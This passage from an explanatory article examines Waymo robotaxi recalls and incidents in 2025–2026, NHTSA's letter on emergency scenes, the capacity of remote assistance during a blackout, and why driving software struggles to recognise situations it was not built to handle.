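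Between 1 October and 9 November, eleven more cars entered closed lanes, without causing any collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. Its new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a fix when it filed the recall.

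The June update clearly didn't solve the problem. There were 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The rate per mile may have changed more than these counts did, because the fleet had grown in the meantime and Waymo had restricted its freeway driving during part of the earlier period.

The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day, seven on another and three on 9 November. Every car runs much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had warned about repeatable errors of this kind. When a human misreads a row of cones, the mistake is usually limited to that driver. Shared software also means that one correction can repair Waymo's whole fleet.

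In a stranger case from the same month, Rivers reports, police were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, driving slowly across the lanes. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and moved briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. A planner that treats the police cars as ordinary slow vehicles may try to pass them, so to stay behind, it needs to account for why they are driving slowly.

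A second recall in November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes the crash behind it, which happened in May. A car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of view. Waymo found that the software didn't reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was hidden. The company completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

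The system here lacked the general rule that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. Once learned, this rule can be applied to a police officer, a road worker or a crossing guard, whether they are hidden by a lorry or by fog. Recordings in which the officer always stays visible give a system little evidence that the instruction is separate from the image of the raised hand.

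### A blackout and a crowd with fireworks

In December 2025, a fire cut power to parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that stationary cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

A single dark traffic light is a fairly ordinary situation, and Californian drivers must treat it as an all-way stop. It was unusual for so many lights to be dark at once in a city with many robotaxis, and a test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

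On 4 July 2026 a Waymo car carrying a passenger drove into an intersection where people were setting off illegal fireworks, and ran over one of the fireworks. The passenger asked, "Are we on fire, dude?", according to ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*. That weekend other Waymo cars ran out of charge while standing in traffic, and tow trucks had to remove them. None of the recalls described here deals with fireworks. Crowds in the road, sparks and smoke are each familiar, but a data set may contain few scenes that combine them. The safest response would probably have been to stop well short of the crowd, even if the software could not identify what was burning.

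### The regulator's letter on emergency scenes

Four days later, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He told developers to make the problem a priority and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

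The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo, which had driverless service in 11 cities at the time, as the obvious target. Waymo had already listed a better response to emergency vehicles near construction zones among its June software changes. The November recall over hand signals deals with another part of Morrison's complaint.

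An event that is rare for one driver can be common for a large fleet. Based on Waymo's mileage totals for March and June, its fleet was driving about 560,000 miles a day. If a car came across an emergency scene once every 100,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every eight years, while Waymo's fleet would encounter five or six a day. A company can't reasonably treat something that happens to its cars every day as unforeseeable.

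Morrison is therefore right about emergency scenes as a category, but any particular scene can still combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, a fire engine may block two lanes while a hose lies across the third and an officer waves cars over the pavement.

By this standard, most of Waymo's recalled failures did not involve rare events. School buses run on every school day, and traffic officers are a normal part of city driving. Waymo's researchers had made roadworks one of the eleven groups of scenes in WOD-E2E. According to Arizona Digital Free Press, federal investigators had also examined how Waymo's cars entered construction zones, in an earlier inquiry that has since closed. Floods are less frequent but predictable in some places. The blackout, the rolling roadblock and the fireworks are closer to what people usually call edge cases.

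Another event involved a familiar hazard that was hard to avoid. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Head Topics reports that the car was going about 17 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone. A careful human might also have hit the child. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly past double-parked cars at drop-off time.

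### Stopping safely and asking a person

When the software can't choose a response, Waymo's cars can stop or ask a remote assistant, who sends information or advice but doesn't steer. Both options can help in situations that nobody anticipated. A car can stop in front of an object it can't identify, and the assistant can draw on a lifetime of experience outside driving. An assistant who sees a film crew's fake police car on camera will probably understand immediately what it is, even if the fleet has never recorded one.

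Stopping works best on a quiet street. On a freeway it risks a collision from behind, and at a fire it can block the next fire engine. Remote assistance can also fail because the human assistant is wrong, as in Austin. A brief question about one detail may leave out things that someone at the scene would notice, such as children waiting at the kerb.

The number of assistants sets another limit. If a city had 1,000 robotaxis and each asked a question every two hours, about eight questions would arrive per minute. Ten assistants who each took 30 seconds per question could answer 20 a minute, so they would easily keep up.

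Now suppose the power fails, and every car comes to a dark traffic light after two minutes of driving and asks for help. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $\mu$ the number of answers per minute, $d$ the minutes a car drives between questions, and $W$ the minutes it waits for an answer. Each car then asks once every $d + W$ minutes. Once the queue has built up, questions arrive only as fast as the assistants answer them, so

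$$\frac{N}{d+W} = \mu, \qquad W = \frac{N}{\mu} - d = \frac{1000}{20} - 2 = 48 \text{ minutes}.$$

A car would stand still for 48 minutes after every two minutes of driving. Doubling the number of assistants would only cut the wait to 23 minutes, and avoiding a queue would take 250. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system that works well on normal days can jam within minutes. Waiting cars also block other traffic, including the crews sent to move them.

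Companies usually plan staffing as if cars' questions arrive independently, but in a blackout many arrive at once. Hiring enough assistants for the worst day would be expensive. A company could instead let its cars treat dark lights as all-way stops without asking, or have one assistant confirm the blackout for every car in the area. The second option removes the queue, but one wrong answer would affect hundreds of cars.

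### Recognising when the software is out of its depth

Both fallbacks work only if something triggers them. The Streetsblog piece calls for federal standards that require a robotaxi to recognise situations outside its normal range, take a tested safe action and give people with authority a reliable way to intervene. It also calls for clear limits on what remote assistants can authorise. The principle that a system should identify cases it wasn't designed to handle is called "knowledge limits" in the piece, a term taken from a review of explainable AI by Plamen Angelov and colleagues. Koopman asked for much the same thing in 2018.

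The difficulty is that a system has to detect its own misunderstanding with the same kind of learned model that misunderstood. A common image classifier gives each category it has learned a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, even when none of the categories is right. Suppose the classifier has categories only for shadows, plastic bags and upright pedestrians, and a rider lying in the road gets scores of 5, 1 and 0. The formula gives "shadow" a probability of about 98 per cent, so a rule that triggers a request for help when the top probability is below 90 per cent would not trigger one.

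Engineers can add a category for unknown things, but they need examples to train it, and the next unknown thing may resemble none of them. They can also train several models and look for disagreement, which fails if all the models learned the same mistake from the same data. A third method measures how far a scene lies from the training data, but it would help little with Koopman's two stop-sign scenes, which are nearly identical.

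False alarms limit how sensitive any such detector can be. Suppose Waymo's fleet, which drives 560,000 miles a day, meets a scene it can't handle once every 100,000 miles, and a detector catches nine out of ten of them. That gives about five useful alarms a day. If the detector also raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, it will produce 560 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Each false alarm causes an unnecessary stop or another question for the assistants, who may grow careless when nearly every question is harmless.

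Better detection of unfamiliar scenes would have helped with only some of Waymo's failures. In January's school-bus case, the car did request help. At the flood, the software had already detected the danger but then responded wrongly. When the officer disappeared behind traffic, the junction probably looked ordinary. In the autumn of 2025, the cars recognised the school buses but wrongly calculated that they were in the way, and a detector for unusual scenes would be unlikely to flag a school bus on a weekday morning.
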